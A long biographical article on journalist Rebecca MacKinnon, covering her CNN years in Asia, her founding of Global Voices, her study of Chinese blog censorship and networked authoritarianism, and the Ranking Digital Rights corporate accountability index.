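# Rebecca MacKinnon's career: from CNN in Beijing to global advocacy at the Wikimedia Foundation

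## Who is Rebecca MacKinnon, and why did she leave CNN?

Rebecca MacKinnon is an American journalist, author and advocate who has worked on free expression and privacy online since 2004. Before that, she reported from Asia for CNN and ran its Beijing and Tokyo bureaus. According to her profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, she now writes and organizes discussions about freedom and democracy in the age of AI.

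MacKinnon joined CNN in Beijing in 1992, became bureau chief there in 1998 and moved to Tokyo in 2001. In early 2004 she took leave for a fellowship at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies the press and politics, and she resigned from CNN that March. From 2004 to 2006 she was a research fellow at the Berkman Center (now the Berkman Klein Center), where she and Ethan Zuckerman founded Global Voices, a site that gathers blogs from around the world. According to CircleID's *Rebecca MacKinnon*, she taught at the University of Hong Kong in 2007 and 2008, held an Open Society Institute fellowship in 2009 and was a visiting fellow at Princeton in spring 2010. She joined the New America Foundation, a think tank, that September. Her book *Consent of the Networked* came out in 2012, and in 2013 she founded Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology and telecommunications companies on their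 respect for users' rights. From 2021 to 2025 she led public policy advocacy at the Wikimedia Foundation, the host of Wikipedia. In 2026 she returned to the Berkman Klein Center as a fellow.

### Reporting from Beijing and Tokyo

MacKinnon graduated from Harvard in 1991 with a degree in government and went to Taiwan as a Fulbright scholar, where she also freelanced for *Newsweek* and other publications. Accounts of her first job at CNN differ a little. According to the Shorenstein Center's staff profile, *Rebecca MacKinnon*, she started in Beijing as a producer, but Lang (2005) wrote in *Rebecca MacKinnon, Pretend Tourist No More* that she had worked her way up from assistant. She began reporting on air in 1996.

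Sources also differ on when her Tokyo post ended. A biographical note from 2004 gives 2003, while her Harvard profile gives 2004. Both are probably right in a sense, because she left Tokyo around the turn of the year but CNN was still holding the job for her when she resigned.

Her reports from those years suggest how she saw her job. In April 2001 China released the 24 crew members of an American surveillance plane that had collided with a Chinese fighter, killing the fighter's pilot. Chinese newspapers declared victory because Washington had said it was sorry. But in CNN's *To Many Chinese, Spy Plane Standoff Ended Too Soon* (2001), MacKinnon, live from Beijing, told American viewers that many people she had met in the street thought their government had released the crew too early and should have got compensation first. She also found complaints, both on the street and in Chinese internet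 chat rooms, that the United States was treating China with arrogance.

That autumn CNN sent her to Peshawar in Pakistan, near the Afghan border, while American aircraft were bombing the Taliban. On 2 November, in CNN's *Lack of Registration Causes Problems for Afghan Refugees* (2001), she reported that refugees at the Jalozai camp needed a registration card to draw food rations. Pakistan had closed the border and was registering very few new arrivals, so most of the more than 2,000 Afghans who reached the province each day could not draw rations. Staff at a makeshift hospital in the camp were seeing 100 malnourished babies a day.

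MacKinnon later wrote about this assignment in *Priorities of American Global TV* (2004), an essay on how commercial pressure affects foreign news. In late October 2001, she recalled, CNN's chairman, Walter Isaacson, sent a memo to all international reporters. He called it "perverse to focus too much on the casualties or hardship in Afghanistan" and required every report on Afghan casualties to mention the Taliban's use of civilian shields and their sheltering of terrorists. Someone leaked the memo, and many Pakistani newspapers printed it on their front pages. People in Peshawar who already considered her team American propagandists could now cite it as proof. MacKinnon thought the casualties were increasing sympathy for the Taliban in western Pakistan and therefore mattered to viewers at home. But after the memo, she wrote, producers in the United States became much less willing to run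 any stories about casualties.

CNN aired the Jalozai report after the memo, so it had not stopped covering hardship altogether. The report was more about hunger and paperwork than bombs. When it ended, the anchor reminded viewers that Afghans had been fleeing long before the American campaign began. Nothing in the transcript connects the anchor's remark to Isaacson's instruction, though it is the sort of balancing Isaacson had asked for.

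She also covered North Korea for CNN. She visited five times and reported from South Korea on the standoff over the North's nuclear programme. From autumn 2002 on, she and her colleagues tried several times to get permission for another visit but failed.

### How a prime minister missed American screens

The episode MacKinnon returned to most often took place in November 2003, when Japan's prime minister, Junichiro Koizumi, wanted to send non-combat troops to Iraq. It would be Japan's first military dispatch to a war-torn country since the Second World War, and polls showed that most Japanese opposed it. On 14 November, in CNN's *Japan Has Postponed Sending Non-Combat Troops into Iraq* (2003), MacKinnon told viewers in the United States that the constitution bars Japanese forces from waging war overseas, and that Koizumi's critics feared a humanitarian mission could be drawn into combat.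 A few days later Koizumi gave her a half-hour interview, most of it about Iraq. He defended President Bush and spoke of good against evil, but he also hoped that Washington would cooperate more closely with the United Nations.

CNN ran two main English-language channels, CNN International for viewers abroad and a domestic channel that MacKinnon calls CNN USA. According to her essay, she finished the interview in the early afternoon, Tokyo time, and her team hurried back to the bureau, edited it and sent it by satellite to headquarters in Atlanta, where all CNN channels could use it. The international assignment desk had told the producers of every news programme on both channels that the interview was coming, and each producer decided independently whether to air it. Top management set budgets and the general direction of coverage for stories as large as the Iraq war, but mid-level producers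 chose what aired from hour to hour.

CNN International began airing the Koizumi interview at once and repeated it over 24 hours. It was very early morning on the American east coast, and MacKinnon expected the domestic breakfast programmes to use little of it, perhaps a soundbite or two. Editors on the international desk lobbied for that, but the programmes' producers replied that they had no room. By the evening a court ruling on gay marriage had displaced most other stories, and CNN USA never broadcast any of the interview.

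MacKinnon named four stories that took his place: the court ruling, an interview with Secretary of State Colin Powell, one with Private Jessica Lynch, whom Iraqi forces had captured and American troops had rescued, and "updates" on the trial of the singer Michael Jackson. CNN's transcripts mostly support her account. Powell spoke to the network on 17 November, according to *Powell Urges Europe to Join in Rebuilding Iraq* (2003). CNN's *Jessica Lynch Interview* (2003) aired on the morning of the 18th, and that afternoon CNN's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Ban on Same-Sex Marriage* (2003) led with the ruling. The day was therefore very probably 18 November. The Jackson story fits less well, because he was not yet on trial, and the news of his arrest warrant, which opened CNN's *Arrest Warrant Issued for Michael Jackson; Bush Faces Protesters in U.K* (2003), came on the evening of the 19th.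 MacKinnon seems to have combined events from two days, or to have remembered an early stage of the case as the trial.

The Lynch transcript supports MacKinnon's argument, perhaps more than she knew. The anchor had recorded the conversation with Lynch and the co-author of her new book beforehand, and the programme held back a second part for the nine o'clock hour. The story was unlikely to be out of date by the afternoon, so when the producers said they had no room, they meant that they preferred other things.

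But this was one interview on a busy news day, and MacKinnon herself was certain that CNN USA would have used it if Koizumi had been free a month earlier, when Bush was visiting Tokyo. Her 14 November report did air in the United States, on the day Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was in town. Both examples suggest that a foreign story could reach American viewers when an American was already part of it. Although the interview was missing from American television, CNN's website had a story on it dated 19 November, which MacKinnon cited in her Harvard paper, *The World-Wide Conversation* (2004).

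### Her explanation

MacKinnon attributed this to ratings rather than politics. She had found no sign that producers were protecting the Bush administration or considering the national interest at all. Their jobs depended on ratings, and executives compared each hour's audience with those of rival channels. One of them told her that "we are fighting for every 15 seconds of airtime!" A Japanese politician dubbed into English gave viewers a reason to change the channel.

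In MacKinnon's account, money turned this from a producer's habit into a company-wide rule. Fox News had been drawing more viewers than CNN since 2002. CNN was still more profitable, but its profits had grown by 15 per cent in the latest year and Fox's by 60. Most of CNN's profit came from advertising on the domestic channel, and CNN International brought in only a fraction as much. During 2003 it became very hard, and usually impossible, for a bureau chief to get a travel budget for a story that no American programme wanted, whatever CNN International needed. Assignment editors urged correspondents to pitch directly to the domestic shows. Around the end of the year, executives told the foreign bureau chiefs, who formally reported to CNN International, that CNN USA came first. The Koizumi interview had avoided this restriction because MacKinnon already lived in Tokyo, so CNN paid only for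 the satellite time.

When MacKinnon joined CNN in 1992, it still belonged to its founder, Ted Turner. She told Lang that reporters who made a strong case that a story mattered could expect to get the funds for it. After Turner Broadcasting merged with Time Warner in 1996, Time Warner's share price became a central concern of management. Time Warner then merged with the internet company AOL, and the collapse of the stock market bubble in 2000 and 2001 left the combined company's shares low and its managers under orders to raise profits.

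In the autumn of 2003, Time Warner's chief executive, Richard Parsons, visited Tokyo and took questions from local managers, whose businesses ranged from films to music. MacKinnon asked whether CNN and *Time* magazine had a special responsibility to educate the public, or whether news was a commodity like anything else the group sold. By her account, Parsons replied that he viewed CNN no differently from any other company Time Warner owned. In the interview with Lang, she summarized his view in her own words: "It might as well be toothpaste."

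She reported several facts that don't fit the theory neatly. CNN spent millions covering the invasion of Iraq, knowing it would lose advertising in the first weeks. She explained that management hoped to win back its lead over Fox, which it failed to do. Viewers abroad also did not always want the more international channel. In spring 2003, CNN's Japanese distributor began showing CNN USA in the morning and evening peak hours because its market research had found that Japanese audiences preferred it. That fits a theory about profit but is harder to reconcile with the idea that only Americans were getting the news they had been trained to want.

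### The resignation

MacKinnon was on a long-planned leave at the Shorenstein Center, studying what weblogs could do for foreign news and running one about North Korea, when a new management team at CNN called to explain what it expected on her return. She wrote in a review for Nieman Reports in early 2005 that her boss had said her expertise on Northeast Asia was "getting in the way" of the stories the American channel wanted. The boss asked her to cover the region more as a tourist would, and suggested that her stories would improve if she wrote the scripts before doing the interviews. After the call, MacKinnon realised that she dreaded going back. She had no debts or dependents, and she resigned in March 2004.

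All of this is her own account. She told the story at least four times between 2004 and 2005, and none of those versions includes a response from CNN. The core stays the same, but the tone hardens. In *The World-Wide Conversation*, the version closest to the event, she said she had "no direct beef" with her employers, who had "always been good to me and supportive of my career", and she did not mention the tourist. By June 2005 she was telling Lang that she was no "infotainment news bunny". She may simply have felt freer to talk by then, and the remark about her expertise already appears in 2004.

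Other people support parts of MacKinnon's broader account. The *Washington Post* reported on Isaacson's memo at the time. Turner wrote in 2004 that under him CNN would "bust the budget" for a story, though he may not be impartial, having lost the company he founded. Christiane Amanpour, one of CNN's best-known correspondents, said in 2003 that the press had "self-muzzled" over Iraq. MacKinnon is the only source for Parsons's answer and the telephone call.

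Bonnie Anderson, a former CNN vice president, saw similar problems in television news but wanted frustrated journalists to stay in their newsrooms and fight for better standards. CNN fired her in 2001, in her view because she had resisted discriminatory hiring, and in 2004 she published *News Flash*, a book about the damage that ratings and share prices were doing to television news. MacKinnon, who reviewed it for Nieman Reports, recognised the CNN she had known and acknowledged that she had done the reverse of what Anderson advised. She agreed that journalists had a duty to report what the public would rather not hear, but thought the advice suited a kind of television that was fast disappearing, now that anyone with a laptop could publish. Her forecast was far too early for cable news, but it was a good enough reason for a reporter with no dependents to leave.

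MacKinnon ends her essay by urging citizens to compare sources and demand better information, since she thought it unrealistic to expect commercial broadcasters to pursue anything but profit. Zuckerman, by then her friend and colleague at Harvard, admired the piece but thought this "a partial solution at best". He wrote that he did not know enough about North Asia to read the news from there critically and relied on people like MacKinnon to do it for him.

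## How did she move from television to Global Voices and the study of Chinese censorship?

MacKinnon started her blog, North Korea Zone, in early February 2004, while CNN was still holding her job in Tokyo. She wanted to find out what a trained journalist could do with a blog that she could not do on television. North Korea made a good test because it had shut out American reporters since late 2002, but European tourists, diplomats, aid workers and businesspeople still travelled there. Many of them had seen more of the country than the press had, and she hoped they would write for her.

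### North Korea Zone

MacKinnon set up the site in under two hours using Typepad, a commercial blogging service. Running it took anywhere from an hour to a full working day. She went through readers' e-mails, South Korean news sites and a feed of new posts from other blogs, linked to whatever she thought her readers had missed, and added her own analysis. A South Korean graduate student summarised the Korean-language press two or three times a week. Readers could e-mail her, write guest posts at her invitation, or comment without permission. She deleted nothing except a couple of comments asking for money.

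She estimated that readers supplied more than half of the material, mostly without being asked. A British diplomat who had set up the embassy in Pyongyang sent an account, an aid worker wrote anonymously about living in the country, and tourists shared their travel diaries. North Korean media prominently quoted the chairman of a pro-North Korean organisation in the United States, and one reader found that he was a homeless person living in Oregon. Two former members of the American forces debated North Korea's attack capabilities in such detail that a military officer warned them about operational security. When MacKinnon overestimated the turnout at a rally in Washington, one reader accused her of lying, and information from others who had been there persuaded her that her figure was too high.

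She could also publish her failures, which television audiences seldom heard about. In March she asked Alejandro Cao de Benos, a Spanish-born representative of the North Korean government, to let her join a group he was taking there. He refused, mainly because she had published an interview with a German human rights activist. She posted the exchange, and a reader replied with a link to a video in which Cao de Benos declared his love for Kim Jong Il and at one point sang about it.

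The site averaged about 500 visitors a day. On 22 April 2004 a train exploded at Ryongchon in North Korea, killing hundreds. The site had more than 5,000 visitors the next day and about 1,500 the day after. MacKinnon had hoped to make up for what the mainstream media left out, but she saw that her traffic rose and fell with their coverage. Zuckerman was finding the same thing on a larger scale. Bloggers wrote proportionally even more about Iraq than commercial news organisations did, and even less about most African countries. MacKinnon argued that a specialist blog would at least have background and first-hand accounts available when a crisis sent people looking.

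She was hopeful about participatory media (online media, such as blogs, whose readers also publish, comment and make corrections), but with reservations. She thought "audience" was the wrong word for people who supplied and tested so much of the information, and preferred "information community". Such communities could cover subjects that made no money, and people in different countries could talk without going through a government or a broadcaster. But she called her own blog "largely derivative". It could not have covered the explosion without professional reports from South Korea and the Chinese border, and somebody had to pay those reporters. The blog also had no business model. She suggested that such a project might survive as a non-profit on grants and donations, which is roughly what Global Voices became.

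### Global Voices

Zuckerman had spent five years commuting between Massachusetts and West Africa to build a technology training organisation, and he found that American news coverage hardly resembled the Africa he knew. In an appeal for donations, Zuckerman (2025) traced Global Voices to Bloggercon, a gathering at Harvard to which he and MacKinnon had invited bloggers they admired from around the world. According to Global Voices (2014), MacKinnon published the site's first post, the agenda for a meeting on 11 December, at 10:03 p.m. on 26 October 2004.

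The Open Society Institute, a grant-making foundation, paid to fly in bloggers from several countries, and others simply turned up. Writing for Global Voices on its fifth anniversary, MacKinnon described the day as "little more than a structured brainstorming session". The participants left without a plan for a coherent project but agreed to set up a wiki, an online chat channel and a page to collect posts from their own blogs and others like them. They had begun to use the term "bridge bloggers" for people like themselves, who explained one country or language community to readers in another.

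Over the following weeks they wrote a manifesto on the wiki, and on 17 December MacKinnon (2004) posted a revised draft for further changes. The final text defends free speech and universal access to the tools of speech. It also asserts a right to listen, which is less common in free-speech manifestos and closer to MacKinnon's complaint about the Koizumi interview.

By late 2006 the project had a regular method, which MacKinnon and Zuckerman explained in Nieman Reports. Ten part-time editors, all respected bloggers in their regions, picked interesting posts from countries outside North America and Western Europe. They also supervised about 60 volunteers, who wrote longer pieces on what bloggers in their countries were discussing. Seven multilingual bloggers translated posts into English from Chinese, Arabic, Persian, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Russian. The editors labelled everything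 by country and topic and let other sites republish it for free if they credited the original source and linked back.

Translation in the other direction began with readers. A Taiwanese blogger known as Portnoy started translating posts he liked into Chinese for his friends, and MacKinnon, who reads Chinese, wrote to invite him to join. Volunteers later expanded this work into Lingua, which now translates stories into dozens of languages.

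Reuters provided core funding for Global Voices for the first three years and put links to bloggers beside some of its breaking news. Foundations then became a more important source of money. The MacArthur Foundation's *Stichting Global Voices* lists grants beginning with $750,000 over three years in 2008.

Global Voices did not check whether the posts were true. When Lang asked MacKinnon in June 2005 whether this worried her, she replied that readers would have to judge for themselves, because the project had no resources to verify anything. She said they should distrust every source, including traditional media, until it earned their trust. She hoped to publish more about the bloggers the site linked to often. She also thought blogs should supplement the news, and that a journalist who treated one like a Reuters report would be "really dumb".

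This was candid, but it left a lot to readers' judgment. In her own survey of North Korea Zone's visitors, 22 per cent of 191 respondents had said they trusted everything they read on the site. The figure surprised her. The sample was self-selected, but the respondents cared enough about a difficult subject to fill in a questionnaire. She also knew that bloggers were not always who they claimed to be, since an American officer had told her that blogs offered a good opportunity for psychological operations. Editors who knew their regional bloggers could probably spot some impostors, but they could not establish whether an honest blogger had got the facts right.

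### Global Voices today

Global Voices now publishes its own reporting as well as translations. Alongside the newsroom and Lingua, it runs Advox, which campaigns for free speech online, and Rising Voices, which trains people from underrepresented communities to tell their own stories. The MacArthur Foundation put the network at more than 500 bloggers and translators in 2011, more than 1,400 contributors in 2017, and more than 1,000 in 2024, spread across over 180 countries. The foundation's descriptions of the network vary, so the apparent decline since 2017 may partly reflect whom it counted.

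In July 2025 Global Voices (2025) appealed for $250,000 to keep its news and translation sites running. Governments had cut foreign aid, and more organisations were competing for what remained. Readership was growing, but this did not bring in more money because the site has no advertising or paywall. Many grant-makers were also reluctant to pay for staff, Global Voices' largest expense. Zuckerman added that the White House had held up money for the Open Technology Fund, one of the organisations Global Voices worked with. He wrote that he had seen hard times before, but nothing like this. In 2026 the MacArthur Foundation gave $500,000 over two years for general operations, twice the target of the appeal but less per year than its previous large grant, $1.5 million over almost four years from 2022.

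Sources disagree about whether Global Voices became a Dutch foundation in 2008 or 2026. The 2008 date fits the other evidence, since by then the project was moving out of Harvard and winning its own large grants. The 2026 date cannot be right, because the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Global Voices* (2021), last modified in April 2025, already gives an Amsterdam address for Stichting Global Voices ("stichting" is Dutch for foundation). The foundation's address is now in The Hague, and a change of address or paperwork may explain the later date. A separate American charity, Friends of Global Voices, collects tax-deductible donations in the United States.

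MacKinnon and Zuckerman handed over the management of Global Voices long ago, but both sit on its board as founders, according to Global Voices' *Board*. Board members are unpaid. MacKinnon also raises money for Global Voices. In Pledge's *Fight AI slop with Rebecca's Global Voices 2026 fundraiser* (2026), she presents the community as a human antidote to synthetic media. Global Voices refuses to publish articles, translations or illustrations made entirely or mainly with generative AI.

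### Hong Kong and the censorship test

In January 2007 MacKinnon joined the journalism faculty at the University of Hong Kong, where she stayed until early 2009. There she researched censorship by companies that host blogs in China, which foreigners had studied much less than the "Great Firewall", the filtering system that blocks certain foreign websites there. As MacKinnon (2008) explained in Index on Censorship, Chinese bloggers who wanted a meaningful number of readers at home had to use a blog host with servers inside China. Regulators held the host responsible for what its customers wrote and expected it to censor posts that, for example, questioned the crackdown on Tibetan protesters in Lhasa.

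The idea for a test came from Liu Xiaoyuan, a Beijing lawyer who was suing the web portal Sohu for censoring several of his blog posts. He argued that the posts broke neither Chinese law nor Sohu's user agreement, so the company had breached its own contract. A district court threw out the case, and MacKinnon wrote about meeting him during his appeal in a post carried by China Digital Times (2007). Liu told her that he kept blogs on about a dozen services because they all seemed to censor by different criteria.

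MacKinnon did not expect company employees to tell a foreign researcher the truth about blog censorship in any detail, so she measured it from outside. *Studying Chinese blog censorship* (MacKinnon, 2008) describes how her team opened blogs on 15 services, posted the same texts on them and recorded what happened. Most of the services were Chinese, including Baidu, Sina, Sohu and Tianya, but the team also tested MSN Live, MySpace and Yahoo! China. The 108 texts came from sources ranging from the state news agency Xinhua to dissident websites. She kept the most notorious subjects to a minimum because bloggers already expected companies to censor them, and she was more interested in topics that people following current affairs might write about.

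The strictest company deleted more than half of the 108 texts. The most lenient removed one.

No text disappeared from all 15 services. Radio Free Asia's *How China Censors Blogs* gave these results for the most sensitive subjects:

| Text | Services that censored it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| News item about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement | 13 |
| Item on Tibetan independence | 12 |
| Excerpt from an open letter by the Dalai Lama | 9 |
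| Item on the website of the Tiananmen Mothers, who lost relatives in 1989 | 9 |

Companies also often removed posts about corruption, the Olympics and "sudden incidents". They were more lenient with stories that the domestic press had already reported, and most lenient with political satire and humour.

Companies' censorship methods varied as much as the amount they censored. Some software blocked a post outright or held it until an employee had looked at it. Other posts were published but disappeared within hours. A company might replace a post with an apology, hide the post from the public, or replace only the forbidden words with asterisks. Liu, who had sued Sohu, later praised it as the only one of his hosts to put up a notice when it removed something.

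In *China's Censorship 2.0*, published in the online journal First Monday in January 2009, MacKinnon concluded that domestic censorship was highly decentralised and that much politically sensitive writing survived it. Bloggers could probably improve their chances with some knowledge and strategy, as Liu had done. She also concluded that companies had choices, including how much to value their users' rights. A company could no longer say that the government had left it no choice when another on the same list had deleted only one text and stayed in business.

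That last inference needs some care, because the test recorded what companies removed but could not show why. A host might leave a post up because it respected its users, or because it employed too few censors to find it. Newly opened blogs may also attract less scrutiny than well-known ones. But fame could also help: when Liu's whole Sohu blog disappeared in November 2008, the day after he won an international prize, he telephoned an editor and got it back. Still, a gap between one deletion and more than 54 is hard to explain if every company was just following the same detailed orders.

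MacKinnon published the list of services but replaced their names with letters in the results, because she feared the authorities would punish the lenient ones. The precaution was reasonable, but it meant bloggers could not use her chart to choose a host, and readers could not see whether the foreign brands had behaved better than the Chinese ones.

### Networked authoritarianism

The blog test left her wondering why the Communist Party was not in more trouble if so much criticism got through. Many Western commentators thought it soon would be. In 2005 the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof had written that China's leaders were digging the party's grave by giving people broadband. In January 2010 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton warned of a new "information curtain" and compared blog posts to samizdat, the underground literature of the Soviet bloc.

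MacKinnon set out the idea of "networked authoritarianism" in *Networked Authoritarianism in China and Beyond* (MacKinnon, 2010) and developed it in the Journal of Democracy the following April. She used the term for one-party rule that has adapted to the internet. People argue about the country's problems online, the government follows these discussions, and they sometimes expose an injustice or change a policy. The average person therefore feels much freer than under older forms of dictatorship. But nobody has guaranteed rights, elections are not competitive, the courts serve the ruling party, and the authorities jail anyone they consider too much of a threat.

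On this view, online debate can help the party stay in power. MacKinnon drew on the political scientist Yongnian Zheng, who distinguished "voice" from "exit". Voice campaigns ask the state to behave better, and reformist officials can use them against hard-line colleagues. Exit campaigns reject the system, for instance by demanding an end to one-party rule, which gives hard-liners and reformers a common interest in crushing them. If voice mostly succeeds while exit mostly fails, a rise in online activism is not evidence that the regime is weakening.

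She also thought it was a mistake to concentrate on the Great Firewall, because it only controls access to foreign sites. Most Chinese people spent their time on domestic commercial sites, where the state relied on intermediary liability, which makes a company legally responsible for what its users publish. A company that failed to satisfy the government could lose its licence, so large companies had departments to monitor their users. At an industry forum in 2010, an editor at Sina complained that the work was a "real headache" and described round-the-clock monitoring and daily meetings about new government orders. A report of his remarks appeared on Sina's own website but disappeared within a few hours.

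One researcher estimated that the government had also hired at least 280,000 people to post favourable comments. After ethnic riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the government cut off the whole region's internet for six months, and businesspeople had to travel to the neighbouring province to send an e-mail.

MacKinnon (2011), in *Liberation Technology*, argued that internet access was not enough to open China, though it might help, and that governments and companies would have to make difficult decisions about how they used and regulated the internet. This modest claim is easy to defend but rather hard to test, because the party's tolerance of a protest can count as clever adaptation and its suppression of one can count as control. Baogang He and Mark Warren, whose work on "authoritarian deliberation" she used, thought public debate might either stabilise party rule or eventually lead to democracy.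 Other scholars gave more weight to the people pushing back. Guobin Yang saw a "social revolution" in Chinese online activism, and Xiao Qiang (2011), in *Liberation Technology: The Battle for the Chinese Internet*, published in the same issue as MacKinnon's article, examined how technically skilled "information brokers" were spreading uncensored information through the firewall.

Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts later tested part of this account on a much larger scale. They collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese services before the censors reached them, then checked which disappeared. In the abstract, which Backspace reproduced, they reported that censors were mainly trying to stop collective action, and that posts harshly criticising the state were no more likely to be removed than others. This fits MacKinnon's description of a government that lets people complain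 but not organise.

It is harder to reconcile with her emphasis on company discretion, because it suggests that censors at very different firms had much the same aim. In a second study, the three researchers submitted their own posts to 100 sites, as MacKinnon's team had done on 15. According to The Next Web (2013), 66 of the sites reviewed at least some posts before publishing them, while the rest published first and relied on human censors to do any deleting, usually within a day. So companies still differed in how they censored, even if they had less freedom over what to censor than her 2008 results had suggested.

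## How did she turn criticism of internet companies into a way of scoring them?

MacKinnon's test of Chinese blog hosts suggested that companies had some choice about what they censored. In October 2008, shortly before she published it, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo promised to use that choice more carefully. They joined human rights groups, investors and academics to launch the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which sets principles for how companies answer government demands for censorship and user data. MacKinnon sat on the founding board until 2014 and rejoined the organisation in 2026.

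### The Global Network Initiative

Yahoo had the most to explain because its Chinese business had given the police information about the e-mail account of Shi Tao, a journalist. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2005. In early 2006, Congress called Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and Cisco to a hearing about China.

GNI members agree to consider the risks to users before entering a new country or launching a product. When a government makes a demand, they promise to ask for it in writing, read it narrowly, challenge it if it seems unlawful or conflicts with international human rights standards, and tell users what has happened where the law allows it, but they do not promise to break the law.

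To check this, a member company hires a GNI-approved assessor, who reviews the company's policies and how it handled a sample of real demands. The board, which includes the human rights groups, investors and companies, then votes on whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow the principles and improving over time. The public sees only a summary. The first full round, covering the three founding companies, ended in January 2014. It excluded national security demands because of American secrecy law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had already resigned over that problem after Edward Snowden's disclosures.

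GNI's other weakness was that companies could ignore it. For the first few years, the three founders were the only large companies in it, and Facebook did not join until 2013. Members can also leave. Telefónica did so in 2022, Vodafone in 2024 and MTN, a South African operator, in 2025, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026). Vodafone said it would keep following the principles, but outsiders can no longer check this through GNI.

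### "Consent of the Networked"

MacKinnon worked on *Consent of the Networked* during her fellowships at the Open Society Institute, Princeton and New America, and published it in January 2012. The title adapts the democratic idea that a government needs the consent of the governed. She argued that companies such as Facebook and Google were deciding what hundreds of millions of people could say, see and keep private, much as governments do, but that users had no vote on the rules and often no way to appeal. Users clicked "agree" on terms that few of them read and the company could change later. MacKinnon did not think this was the kind of consent citizens give a government.

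One of her cases was an Egyptian Facebook page called "We Are All Khaled Said", named after a young man whom the police had beaten to death. In 2010 it became a centre of opposition to the government. That November, days before a parliamentary election, Facebook took it down because its administrator, a Google employee named Wael Ghonim, had broken the company's rule that people use their real names. He was using a false one to protect himself from the police. The page came back after an Egyptian activist in the United States agreed to run it under her own name. Facebook does not seem to have intended to help the Egyptian government, but a rule with no political purpose had shut down an opposition page at a critical moment.

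After studying how China holds internet companies liable for what their users post, MacKinnon feared that badly written laws in democracies would also turn companies into censors, so she did not think governments should simply take over. She wanted companies to let outsiders check how they handled government demands, and investors and consumers to press them on free expression as they had on pollution and working conditions. She thought lawmakers should require more transparency from companies and government agencies. She also wanted people to support non-commercial parts of the internet and to act as its citizens rather than just its customers.

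The book won the Shorenstein Center's Goldsmith Book Prize. In the *Wall Street Journal*, Luke Allnutt called it "an excellent survey of the Internet's major fault lines". Its comparison between companies and governments is easier to dispute than the survey. Facebook cannot imprison anyone, and a dissatisfied user can close an account far more easily than a citizen can emigrate. This objection is fair, but it applies to some companies more than others. Ghonim could not have taken his followers to another site, and people in many countries can choose from only a few telephone operators, all of which obey the same government.

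### How the ranking works

MacKinnon founded Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) at New America in 2013. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights* describes her book as the programme's "source code". Unlike GNI, a ranking could cover companies that had never agreed to take part.

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) first chooses large companies from several regions. Until 2025, it chose only publicly traded companies, whose investors could put pressure on them. According to the *2019 RDR Index* (2019), researchers look at the parent company, a selection of services, and the business that operates them. A company with a good corporate privacy policy therefore does not earn full marks if its messaging app has a bad one.

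The indicators fall into three categories: governance, freedom of expression and privacy. Each indicator consists of narrower questions, more than 300 altogether in recent editions. Researchers look for the answers in documents the company has published by a cut-off date. A full answer earns 100 points, a partial one 50, and no answer 0. The indicator's score is the average of these points.

One of the indicators for telephone companies deals with network shutdowns, in which a government orders an operator to cut off a region or a service. In 2026 RDR reported these results for 12 operators:

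| What the operator publishes about shutdowns | Operators, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| That a government may require it to shut down a network | 12 |
| How it handles such orders | 8 |
| A commitment to push back against inappropriate orders | 3 |
| Some figures on how often it complies | 3 |
| A commitment to notify the users affected | 1 |

Suppose these five questions made up the whole indicator. An operator fully explains why it may have to shut down a network and how it handles the orders, so it earns 100 points on each of those questions. It gets 50 for publishing incomplete figures on compliance, and zero on each of the last two questions because it publishes nothing about pushing back or notifying users. The total is 250 points, so the operator's average, and its score on the indicator, is 50. RDR combines results like this into a score for each category and then an overall score out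 of 100.

A second researcher checks the answers before RDR sends its preliminary results to the company, which can point out anything the researchers missed. RDR counts only public documents. In 2026 AT&T indicated that it had an internal document on making AI tools "safe" and "responsible", but nobody outside the company could read it.

RDR then publishes the scores, the data behind them and the method, which it lets others reuse. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, lists some early adaptations, including a study of telephone companies' privacy policies in Pakistan and a ranking of internet providers in New York City.

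### The scores from 2015 to 2020

The first Corporate Accountability Index, in November 2015, scored 16 companies on 31 indicators. Google came first with 65 per cent, and Vodafone led the telephone companies with 54. The programme warned in New America's *Ranking Digital Rights Spotlights Corporate Practices Around Privacy, Freedom of Expression* (2015) that even the best companies were "missing the mark in some ways".

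Ranking Digital Rights (2019) explained that the scores measured how far companies were meeting minimum standards. Even a score of 100 would not mean a company was ideal, so 65 was worse than it may sound. Microsoft overtook Google that year, mainly because it had strong governance and applied its policies consistently across its services.

The 2020 index, published in February 2021, covered 26 companies and used 58 indicators. RDR had added questions on algorithms and targeted advertising, such as whether a company assesses how its algorithms affect human rights and whether users can control how it uses their data to target them. Twitter came first with 53 per cent, and Telefónica led the telephone companies with 49. Only two companies scored above 50, as *Putting a check on Big Tech* (Oribhabor and Micek, 2021) pointed out. Most scores fell from the previous edition, but RDR attributes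 this to the new questions, so the fall does not show that companies had become more secretive.

MacKinnon also helped explain why RDR had added them. Ranking Digital Rights lists her as co-author, with Nathalie Maréchal and Jessica Dheere, of *Getting to the Source of Infodemics* (May 2020), the second of two reports on how advertising-based business models spread harmful content. Platforms made more money when they held people's attention and knew enough about them to target advertisements, so deleting bad posts one at a time would leave the incentive in place. The report recommended stronger privacy law, more openness about advertising and better corporate governance, rather than making platforms liable for their users' speech. MacKinnon and Melissa Brown also wrote briefings for investors on the same risks.

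### Do companies change because of it?

Companies notice the ranking. When Telefónica came first, it announced the result on its website. Other organisations use the scores to put pressure on companies. Access Now, a digital rights group, wrote to all 24 companies in the 2019 index, asking each for one improvement (Oribhabor, 2020, *Stepping up to the challenge*). By March 2024 the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024) was coordinating shareholders' talks with 21 companies, based on RDR's data.

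It is harder to show that the ranking changes how companies behave. Gross (2018) reported in *Internet Companies Have More Work to Do on Privacy, Freedom of Expression* that 17 of the 22 companies in the 2018 index had improved, which RDR took as clear evidence of its impact. But the European Union's new data protection law was about to take effect that May, and companies around the world were already rewriting their privacy policies.

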